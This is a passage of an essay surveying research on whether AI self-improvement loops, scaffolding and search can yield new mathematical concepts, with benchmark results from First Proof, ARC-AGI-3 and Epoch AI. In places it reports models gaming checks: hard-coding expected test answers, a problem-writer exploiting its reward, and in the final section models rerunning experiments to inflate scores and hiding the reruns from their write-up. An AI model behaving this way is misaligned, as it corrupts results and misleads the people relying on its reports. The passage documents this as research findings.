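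The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16. Shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by the end the model was mostly reusing ones it had found earlier. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits and applied them to variables it hadn't practised on. They also cite two earlier studies on this side of the dispute. ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, reports that prolonged training let models solve problems that the base model missed even after many attempts. Yuan and colleagues found evidence of the same effect when models had to combine skills.

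A simpler flywheel, which trained the model only to imitate its successful attempts, did worse in the same experiment. The model improved quickly and then stopped improving. An attempt can succeed by luck despite a false step, and imitation then teaches that step along with the rest. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a false step appears in 1 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, which help show which steps are bad. It scores each attempt relative to the average, so the false step gets +0.75 once and −0.25 nine times, a total of −1.5, and is discouraged.

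These shortcuts are the best experimental support so far for Arnold's view of concepts. Each one shortens a long search, as a named intermediate concept would, and the model learned to use it fluently without anyone defining it. Benson-Tilsen could reply that "bae becomes a" only abbreviates two rules the model already knew, whereas accepting the square root of −1 as a number meant changing the rules. The experiment doesn't test this objection, because none of its problems required changing the rules.

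Training needs outside help with problems that the model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model wrote solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of the student's ability before reinforcement learning began. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a small model could solve a wider range of problems after imitating a stronger one. But a frontier model has no stronger teacher, and nobody can write a solution that depends on an undiscovered concept.

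*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) accepts that most of what this training does is sharpening. It treats success over many attempts (pass@*k*) as the clearest practical sign of varied reasoning, but not as proof that a model has found a new strategy. Pass@*k* can't distinguish a new idea from an old one that has become far more likely.

### How the loop breaks down

Models tend to learn to exploit any weakness in the verifier used to train them. A model may make a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Lean is much harder to exploit, but it only checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving. This became a problem when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide from their loop, so that the problem-writer's reward depended only on how often the prover succeeded. The problem-writer learned to make problems hard by making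 them long and messy. More than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that", and they did little to help with the original theorems.

The Guide prevented this, but people supplied some of its criteria. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems it produced, noted their flaws and instructed the Guide to give such problems lower scores. A loop in an unfamiliar field would need a person or model that could recognize bad problems there.

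Loops also lose variety. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model began 16 solutions in about 3 different ways, while the base model began them in nearly 16. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, the problems a model poses for itself stop changing much, and that the usual measures of diversity miss this. It suggests that games avoid this loss of variety because their rules keep the play meaningful. Word problems have no equivalent of the chess opponent who exploits a stale opening.

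*Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) reports that a system called R-Zero, which started without any human problems, got worse after several rounds. The paper also uses a mathematical model in which a prover may forget anything it isn't currently practising. In this model, a curriculum that records which problem each new one came from, and avoids going straight back to it, can tolerate more training error and still expand the prover's knowledge. This is encouraging because keeping such a record takes few resources, but a real prover's problems don't form a neat network with known neighbours.

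Reusing output without filtering it causes model collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues, among others, showing that models trained repeatedly on their own output can gradually lose the range of the original data. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a rare idea, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea, in which case the successor can't learn it from them or pass it on. Rare ideas disappear first, which makes the loop less likely to produce unusual ones. A verifier removes false documents but doesn't restore missing ones, so developers also need to keep the original human text in the training data.

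Many subjects have no automatic way to check answers. A developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct, but then training also rewards any mistake that most attempts share. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study which argues that self-play needs both a filter on what enters the training data and a reward tied to something real. According to the study, self-play normally collapses when either fails.

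### Whether small advances add up

In a discussion of Cole Wyeth's sceptical view of language models, a commenter argued that the loop could teach a model to pose good problems as well as solve them. The commenter's example was a model trained on fairly difficult open problems in mathematics, with a proof checker as the verifier. The model would fail at most of them until it learned to make partial progress by trying simpler cases or related questions, and some of those smaller results would be new. It would learn to find interesting problems because doing so would help it solve hard ones, and with enough scale it would become an independent researcher. The commenter pointed out that people often work this way too.

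Wyeth thought this amounted to saying that a model that can make a little progress can make any amount by repeating it, and he denied that conceptual insight generally builds up like that. The argument also assumes that the advances don't shrink too quickly. If each is half the size of the one before, a million of them add up to less than twice the first. In the domino puzzle, ruling out one arrangement after another is steady progress, but it never leads to the idea of colouring the squares. Another reply was that an ability doesn't appear just because it would be useful. Telepathy would help social animals, but evolution hasn't produced it.

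The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports both sides. The theorem states that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Over two centuries mathematicians proved it for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 7, but proving it one exponent at a time could never have covered every *n*. Attempts at a general proof relied on a kind of factorisation that fails for some of the numbers involved. Ernst Kummer, who was studying those numbers partly for other reasons, invented "ideal numbers" to repair the factorisation and proved the theorem for a large class of exponents at once. Proving the small cases did not produce this new concept, but work on the problem helped to show where the existing method failed.

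Bailey and colleagues' loop partly tests the commenter's idea, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge which subproblems will help with a goal. The model could do this, at least for school and undergraduate mathematics, but it had the ability before the loop began, and further training on difficulty alone destroyed it. This is nearly the opposite of what the commenter predicted. The test isn't quite fair, because the writer never earned a reward for the proof of the original theorem, as it would in the commenter's version. But a reward that arrives only after a long and mostly unsuccessful project would provide very little information about which of the many subproblems had helped.

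Wyeth also doubted that models could solve difficult new problems unless somebody supplied most of the solution. The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that he was too pessimistic about that. But it doesn't refute his point about concepts, because a model may solve many hard problems without any of the solutions making the next conceptual step easier.

Benson-Tilsen's objection to "we just need self-play" goes further, because he thinks evolution and children use a much richer kind of self-play. For an evolving species, other animals change what counts as success, and children make up new games as well as new moves. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he accepts that a big enough artificial evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he expects most attempts to stall because the shortcuts that save computing power also remove important directions of search. The plateaus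 in self-play look very much like this. A store of short Python programs takes little computing power to check, partly because it leaves out nearly everything else a mind might learn from. Still, the Guide got one loop past an earlier limit, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't explain how to tell which plateaus better engineering can remove.

### What each lesson costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was also starting to need too much computing power to improve AI much further. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, at most one bit of information. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining. The hardest problems need the most computing power. If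 one attempt in a million succeeds, the model has to write about 10 billion tokens to find one solution it can learn from.

Ord took his figures from charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. Letting a model think for 100 times as long typically raised its score on a test such as the AIME from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. He estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning. The early gains had needed little computing power because developers started from so little reinforcement learning, but by mid-2025 xAI seemed to be using as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total cost of training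 by five to ten. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

Commenters replied that pretraining hadn't stalled as badly as Ord thought, and that developers were improving the data as well as adding computing power. His estimates also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better method can get more from each attempt. Results in the year since then, such as the leap in ARC-AGI-2 scores between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, count against his conclusion that progress from computing power would slow down. But the laboratories don't publish how much of such a gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking or better pretraining, so he could still be right about how much computing power reinforcement learning itself needs.

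The flywheel is another answer to Ord, because models have to make each discovery only once. If a model finds a proof after a million attempts, its successor can train on the finished proof and get a correction at every token, as in pretraining. Yue and colleagues' result with stronger teachers suggests that models can learn to solve a wider range of problems this way. But a model still has to succeed first, and if a problem needs a concept that the model has almost no chance of producing, a million attempts may yield nothing to train the next model on.

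## What scaffolding and repeated search add

A data flywheel can't teach a model to solve a problem until something has solved it once. Scaffolding and repeated search are meant to get that first solution from a trained model by using more computing power on the problem.

The simplest design has the model try many times and keeps whatever passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

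1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

One chance in 10,000 sounds hopeless, but 10,000 such attempts succeed 63% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AI attempts at research mathematics have become cheap. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt ten problems for $36 in total. At that price, 10,000 attempts at one problem would cost about $36,000. But if each attempt had a one in 100 million chance of success, finding a solution would cost something like $360 million.

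Arnold's side of the dispute with Benson-Tilsen has to show that, on problems that need a new concept, *p* is large enough for a practical number of attempts to succeed, or that training and scaffolding can make it so. Benson-Tilsen's side has to show that *p* stays negligible on those problems whatever software surrounds the model. Failures alone can't show this, because even 10,000 in a row would establish with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 0.0003.

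Successes are also hard to interpret if nobody knows how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions that laboratories announce "a numerator without a denominator". They tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, giving them $300 to spend on each problem. Only proofs that passed the Lean proof checker counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. In an earlier study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open ones by itself, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

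These rates are averages over very different problems. A system might have an even chance of solving two of them and almost no chance of solving the rest, in which case ten times the budget would produce hardly any more solutions.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Someone also has to find the right attempt among the failures. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. After 10,000 attempts, about 100 wrong answers and one right one will have passed, so picking one of them at random will be wrong 99% of the time. More attempts don't improve those odds, because the right and wrong answers that pass increase in the same proportion.

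A second check with the same error rate would leave about one wrong answer, and a third would usually leave none, as long as the checks make their mistakes independently. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that applies this idea to olympiad problems. A model writes 128 proofs and checks each distinct proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks return usable verdicts and all of those verdicts are favourable. If no proof passes, the model writes four revisions of each of the 32 best, and the search continues for up to eight rounds. One problem can therefore take 1,024 proofs and more than 65,000 checks.

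If each check had only a 10% chance of catching a mistake, a wrong proof would survive 60 independent checks about 0.2% of the time. But the same model writes and checks the proofs, so if it accepts a false lemma once, it may well accept it in every check. Requiring a proof to pass all 60 checks can also exclude correct proofs. If each check wrongly faulted a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof would pass all 60 only 55% of the time.

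Some mistakes are hard for any language model to catch. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers that Aletheia gave to the same First Proof problem. One was valid, and the other contained a well-hidden fatal mistake. GPT-5.4 had trouble stating exactly what the mistake was, partly because there are hardly any explicit counterexamples on the web.

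An exact proof checker rejects every wrong answer, which also lets a team of agents work for weeks without supervision. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes one such system, Aria. One agent lists the lemmas still to be proved, and another writes a first proof of each. If the proof checker Coq rejects a proof, a third agent gets the error message and the unfinished goal, and tries to repair the proof. A fourth tidies up the proofs that pass. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a framework for proving that programs are correct, in about 380 hours of model time, or roughly five minutes per lemma. But the lemmas came from Iris, so Aria never had to decide what was worth proving.

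### One problem through an author-critic loop

Unlike independent attempts, each attempt in a generate-criticise-revise loop starts from the previous one and a list of its faults, so *p* can rise from round to round. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for research mathematics, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as both author and critic.

Suppose the mathematician gives ProofCouncil her lemma about networks. The author writes a proof, a list of references and a file of research notes. Its proof relies on a claim about how many lines can meet at a point, so it has a separate agent test the claim with mathematical software. It also sends a question to a council of three models from different companies, which answer without seeing each other's replies. The software agent finds a nine-point network for which the claim is false. Meanwhile, the critic objects to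 a step that is labeled "standard" but not proved.

In the next round the author gets all of this. It records the false claim in the notes to avoid trying it again, replaces it with a weaker one and writes out the missing step. The critic's memory includes its earlier objections, so it can check whether the author has dealt with them. Because that history may also bias the critic, the system wipes its memory every three rounds. Once the critic accepts the proof, a fresh copy of the critic that hasn't seen the discussion reads it. The system returns the proof only if the fresh critic accepts it too and the author has marked it as finished. Otherwise the loop continues until it runs out of rounds, money or time.

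The fresh critic was useful in First Proof's June 2026 round. On one problem, the critic with a memory accepted drafts in seven rounds, and fresh critics rejected all of those drafts. Human referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. But on another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. On a third, the critic rejected every draft, although the referees judged the result correct apart from minor revisions.

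Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 answers. Five were complete solutions, two more looked promising and eight made useful partial progress. Four contained no errors but made no progress. The other two correctly solved an easier problem than the one the researcher had posed. The critic is unlikely to catch that kind of mistake, because it interprets the question the same way as the answer's author.

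The critic does some of the monitoring that Arnold thought models failed to do for themselves. But a model's review of the logs suggested that ProofCouncil often got stuck, repeatedly patching the same gap without getting closer to a proof. In the domino puzzle, too, a critic could accurately report every failed arrangement without ever prompting the solver to colour the squares. The software agent had a similar limit, being most useful when the author had a definite claim to test and less useful when the whole strategy needed to change.

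### Evolving programs

Evolutionary program search uses a score in place of a critic. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a working program, some instructions and an evaluator that runs and scores each new program. AlphaEvolve picks a few good programs from its store, shows them to a language model and asks for changes. The evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the store. The store also keeps some variety, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a more powerful one to produce better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

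One of AlphaEvolve's successes was in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve reduced it to 48 for matrices whose entries are complex numbers. If a computer applies the new method repeatedly to break up large *n*-by-*n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows as *n*^2.79 instead of *n*^2.81. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

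The system can also write programs that search for candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao and three colleagues used it to evolve search strategies that an ordinary computer can then run. This greatly increases *N*, because a single call to the language model can produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

Repeated search depends on how candidate answers are scored. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve was sensitive to how the score was defined. The score also has to rise as candidates get closer to the answer. A nearly correct proof may score no better than nonsense, and nobody knows how to score a definition by how much mathematics it will eventually lead to.

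Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs, of 100 rounds each, of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure, such as replacing a ring of 14 points with two rings of seven, were more likely to raise the score, but the systems spent less effort on them. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

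Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimisation method, allowing 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one case it scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 after all 100 rounds of the run. So a far older and simpler tool could do much of what looked like discovery late in a run.

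The structural changes are better evidence for Arnold. For 36 breakthroughs, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt again. It almost never wrote the same program, but its new program typically got 76% of the original score. So a model given the right earlier programs had a fair chance of making much of the same progress, and the search had put those programs in the prompt. Still, these were short runs of open systems, and longer runs with stronger models may behave differently.

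### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own unpublished work in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each lemma had a human proof of about five pages or less, which the mathematicians kept encrypted for about a week. The best public models struggled with many of the lemmas when given one attempt at each. The mathematicians then invited anyone to try, but they didn't grade the answers or check how much help the models had received.

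OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that its unreleased model probably solved five problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI first counted problem 2 too, but withdrew that claim after seeing the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Google DeepMind's Aletheia with six. Google DeepMind's own list was 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though the experts it consulted disagreed about problem 8. If both companies' lists are right, the two systems together solved eight of the ten problems.

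Aletheia generates, checks and revises its solutions in a loop, and DeepMind described them as autonomous. OpenAI's solutions were less autonomous. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. A person who can recognise the right proof is doing the checker's job, which is often the hardest part to automate. OpenAI acknowledged that this wasn't a properly controlled test. Some outsiders' entries seemed to come from week-long conversations with a model, which made it even harder to tell how much of the work was the model's.

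Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote in an essay on the results that no outside scaffold had clearly beaten the bare model, given only the problem and a request for a proof.

The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves. The systems had no human help, and the expert referees didn't know which system had written which proof. In the table, a June answer counts as correct if it needed at most minor revisions. An October answer counts as correct if its average score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the threshold that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes.

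| Round | System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | Bare model | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | Bare model | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
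| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's results have probably made Litt's observation out of date. Its lead of one or two problems out of ten could be luck, but *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that in June ProofCouncil did at least as well as the bare model on every problem it answered. A technical fault at OpenAI kept it from answering the tenth, which the bare model solved. In October ProofCouncil also had a "Pro" version of Astra, which nobody tested alone, so some of its lead may have come from a better model.

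Litt's observation still applies to most of the other scaffolds. UCLA's scaffold only tied with the bare model in June, and it cost $4,799 to run compared with $117 for the model. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra by itself. Princeton's and Siege's results are weaker evidence about scaffolding, because a fault disrupted Princeton's run and Siege declined to answer five problems in a round that penalised wrong answers.

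ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, or about $926 for each problem it solved beyond the bare model's seven. For the same money, the organisers could have run the bare model 52 times. If it had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have had a 93% chance of solving it at least once. But someone would then have to find the right proof among the 52 attempts, a job that ProofCouncil's critics do. Comparing ProofCouncil with 52 bare attempts and a simple checker would show how much the loop itself adds.

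### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately gives a system much less to draw on than mathematical research, which has a vast literature. It is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

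Most of this gain came without the adapted setup, which added the last 29.7 points. Both November runs used the same model, so those points came from the software around it. If the adaptation only gave the model a better way to keep track of what it had seen, then the model could already learn those games and the standard setup was hindering it. That would support Arnold's view. If the adaptation included hints about what kinds of rules to expect, then people had done part of the learning. Testing the same setup on games designed after it was finished would help show which explanation is right.

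A model's score measures the model and its setup together. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because people may not have found the right scaffold yet. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model would cope in a setting for which nobody has adapted the software. It also shows quick learning more clearly than the ability to form a concept that people lack, because the games' designers already knew the rules that players had to discover.

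### Generalising a little, for a long time

Litt also suggested that generalising in small steps for a long time may be enough. Even if a model never makes a leap like Einstein's, it could extend a known result slightly, check the extension, then extend that, and eventually get far from anything in its training data.

The June round of First Proof has examples of such short steps. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the mathematician who set it had published for a similar problem. ProofCouncil solved a problem about equations with random noise by using a recent technical lemma in a way the human proof hadn't, and its argument gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Another problem depended on a completely new definition, and the mathematician who set it thought the main difficulty was understanding the definition. All four systems handled it well enough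 to find a counterexample. This partly answers the worry that a model can't work fluently with a new concept, though people supplied this one.

Small steps can also replace a lot of human effort. Two mathematicians had spent four or five months in all on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. The bare GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Its proof followed the same general strategy as theirs, but a referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". But no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. ProofCouncil's answer contained some of the ideas in the human proof but not the most novel one. The bare model cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it.

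Whether a system can reach a distant result through small steps depends on how soon it can tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose the result is 20 steps away and each step offers ten plausible extensions. If only the final result shows which steps were right, there are 10^20 sequences to try. If the system can recognise the right extension immediately, it needs at most 200 tries. Lean can confirm that an extension is true, but this doesn't identify the right one, because nearly all true extensions lead nowhere interesting.

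The square root of −1 is a useful test case because it seems like a leap. In the sixteenth century, Italian algebraists had a formula for solving cubic equations. For *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, which has the solution 4, the formula contains the square root of −121. Rafael Bombelli treated such roots as ordinary numbers in his calculation, and they cancelled out to leave 4. That was a small step with an immediate reward, and a model could plausibly take it, which favours Litt's suggestion. But mathematicians took more than two centuries after Bombelli to settle what these numbers are, and for much of that time they could not have used calculation to choose between the possible ideas.

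First Proof can't yet test that longer process. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a way of describing how they change. First Proof's problems start at Perelman's stage, when the question and the framework already exist. As of June 2026, the organisers had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether an AI system can produce useful definitions and frameworks of its own.

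## Whether models notice their own bad thinking and persist

ProofCouncil gives its author model a separate critic, but mathematicians mostly have to criticise themselves. After a morning's work on a lemma, a mathematician may notice that she has been assuming what she wants to prove, throw the draft away and go back to small cases. This is metacognition, which the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided in 1990 into monitoring (noticing how the thinking is going) and control (changing course as a result). Someone can monitor well but control badly, like a student who knows he hasn't understood a page but turns it anyway.

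Arnold complained that models didn't notice when their work was fake and didn't persist. A rough calculation shows how much those two weaknesses could matter. Suppose that one approach in fifty to a problem works, and that following any approach to the end takes ten hours. Someone who follows every approach to the end needs about 500 hours on average to succeed. Someone who can recognise a hopeless approach after an hour needs about 59, with 49 spent on failures and ten on the success. Even then, anyone who gives up after the first day will probably have nothing. If models lack only these two abilities, improving both should reveal a lot of originality that the models already had.

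### The generator and the assessor

Rafael Harth, another LessWrong writer, argued against short timelines in an early 2025 essay. He divided thinking into a generator, which produces the next thought, and an assessor, which judges whether that thought is good. He expected the assessor to be hard to train because there is no good source of data on the quality of thoughts.

Pretraining teaches a model to generate ideas very well but does little to teach it to assess them, because published work leaves out the ideas its authors rejected. Reinforcement learning teaches assessment indirectly, and mainly where a program can check the answer. A mathematician deciding whether a half-formed definition deserves another week of work has no such check, and new concepts depend on this judgment.

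Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that verifiability is a matter of degree. He says the usual training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check, only more slowly, and that what models learn on checkable tasks partly carries over. One example he gives is progress on LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He allows that a few abilities may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. The first he lists is research taste, a sense of which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. This is nearly what Harth means by an assessor, so the two agree about where models are weakest, but they disagree about whether the weakness will last more than a few years.

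### What models know about their own answers

The simplest kind of monitoring is knowing how likely an answer is to be right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after the further training that made it an assistant.

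Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations on the way developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gets the best score by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers (22%, against 24%), so nearly all the improvement came from declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

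Daniel Litt noticed a similar change in mathematics. He found that OpenAI's o3 almost never admitted failing to find a proof, while GPT-5.2 regularly did. This is one mathematician's experience, but it concerns the fault Arnold complained about. Admitting failure also saves the user a lot of work, because finding the error in a confidently stated false proof can take longer than reading a correct one. The model may have become better at detecting failure or only more likely to report it. Detecting failure matters more when a model works alone, because it has to decide what to try next.

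A harder test is whether a model notices that it has been asked to do something impossible. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from recent mathematics contests so that the statements to be proved were false. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning has made backtracking routine in models. Researchers used to think that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside help. In 2023 Huang, Chen and colleagues asked earlier models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's score on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, because it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

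Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) helps explain what changed. Tsui placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own half-written answer, and tested 14 models that had no reasoning training. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the mistakes in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of these failures. The models could evidently recognise the mistakes but didn't stop to check, and reinforcement learning teaches models to write such words on their own. This result fits Arnold's diagnosis closely. But Tsui's mistakes were visible to anyone who checked the line. A reader won't find a mistake in a failed domino arrangement, so "Wait" would not help there.

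Models are much less reliable at describing what happens inside their own networks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as bread, added it to the network while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In earlier work, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers found that a smaller Claude model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

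This may not hold research back much, because a model can reread its written reasoning even if it can't observe the calculations that produced it. People are also poor at explaining where their ideas came from. But a good mathematician can reliably sense that an approach has stopped being productive long before she can say why. Experiments on injected words don't measure whether models have this sense.

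### Models doing Epoch AI's work

Short questions give models little chance to go wrong gradually, so Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried giving them its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first full round in October, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

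One mistake in that round was clearly a failure of monitoring. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most researchers would check the settings first if a fifth of their runs returned no answer.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

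That last habit is particularly bad for a system meant to improve by itself. A model can produce ten drafts and keep the best, but if it favours whatever sounds like its own writing, more drafts will only give it more writing of the same kind. Relying on first attempts is easier to fix, since software can prompt it for a second one.

The result is a bit less damning than "none of six" suggests. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, so its test will keep showing failures even as models improve. For example, it dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Still, the gap between the two leading models shows that benchmark scores, which mostly come from tasks with clear answers, are a poor guide to this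 kind of judgment.

### Noticing and carrying on anyway

Another Epoch experiment, InnovationEval, tested monitoring, persistence and originality together. Researchers asked models to invent a technique for training language models after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and decide what to do next.

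Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier ones. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models then reran nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and reported inflated results. If ten runs differ only by luck, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which can easily look like a discovery. According to Owen and Bye, the models' transcripts show that both recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

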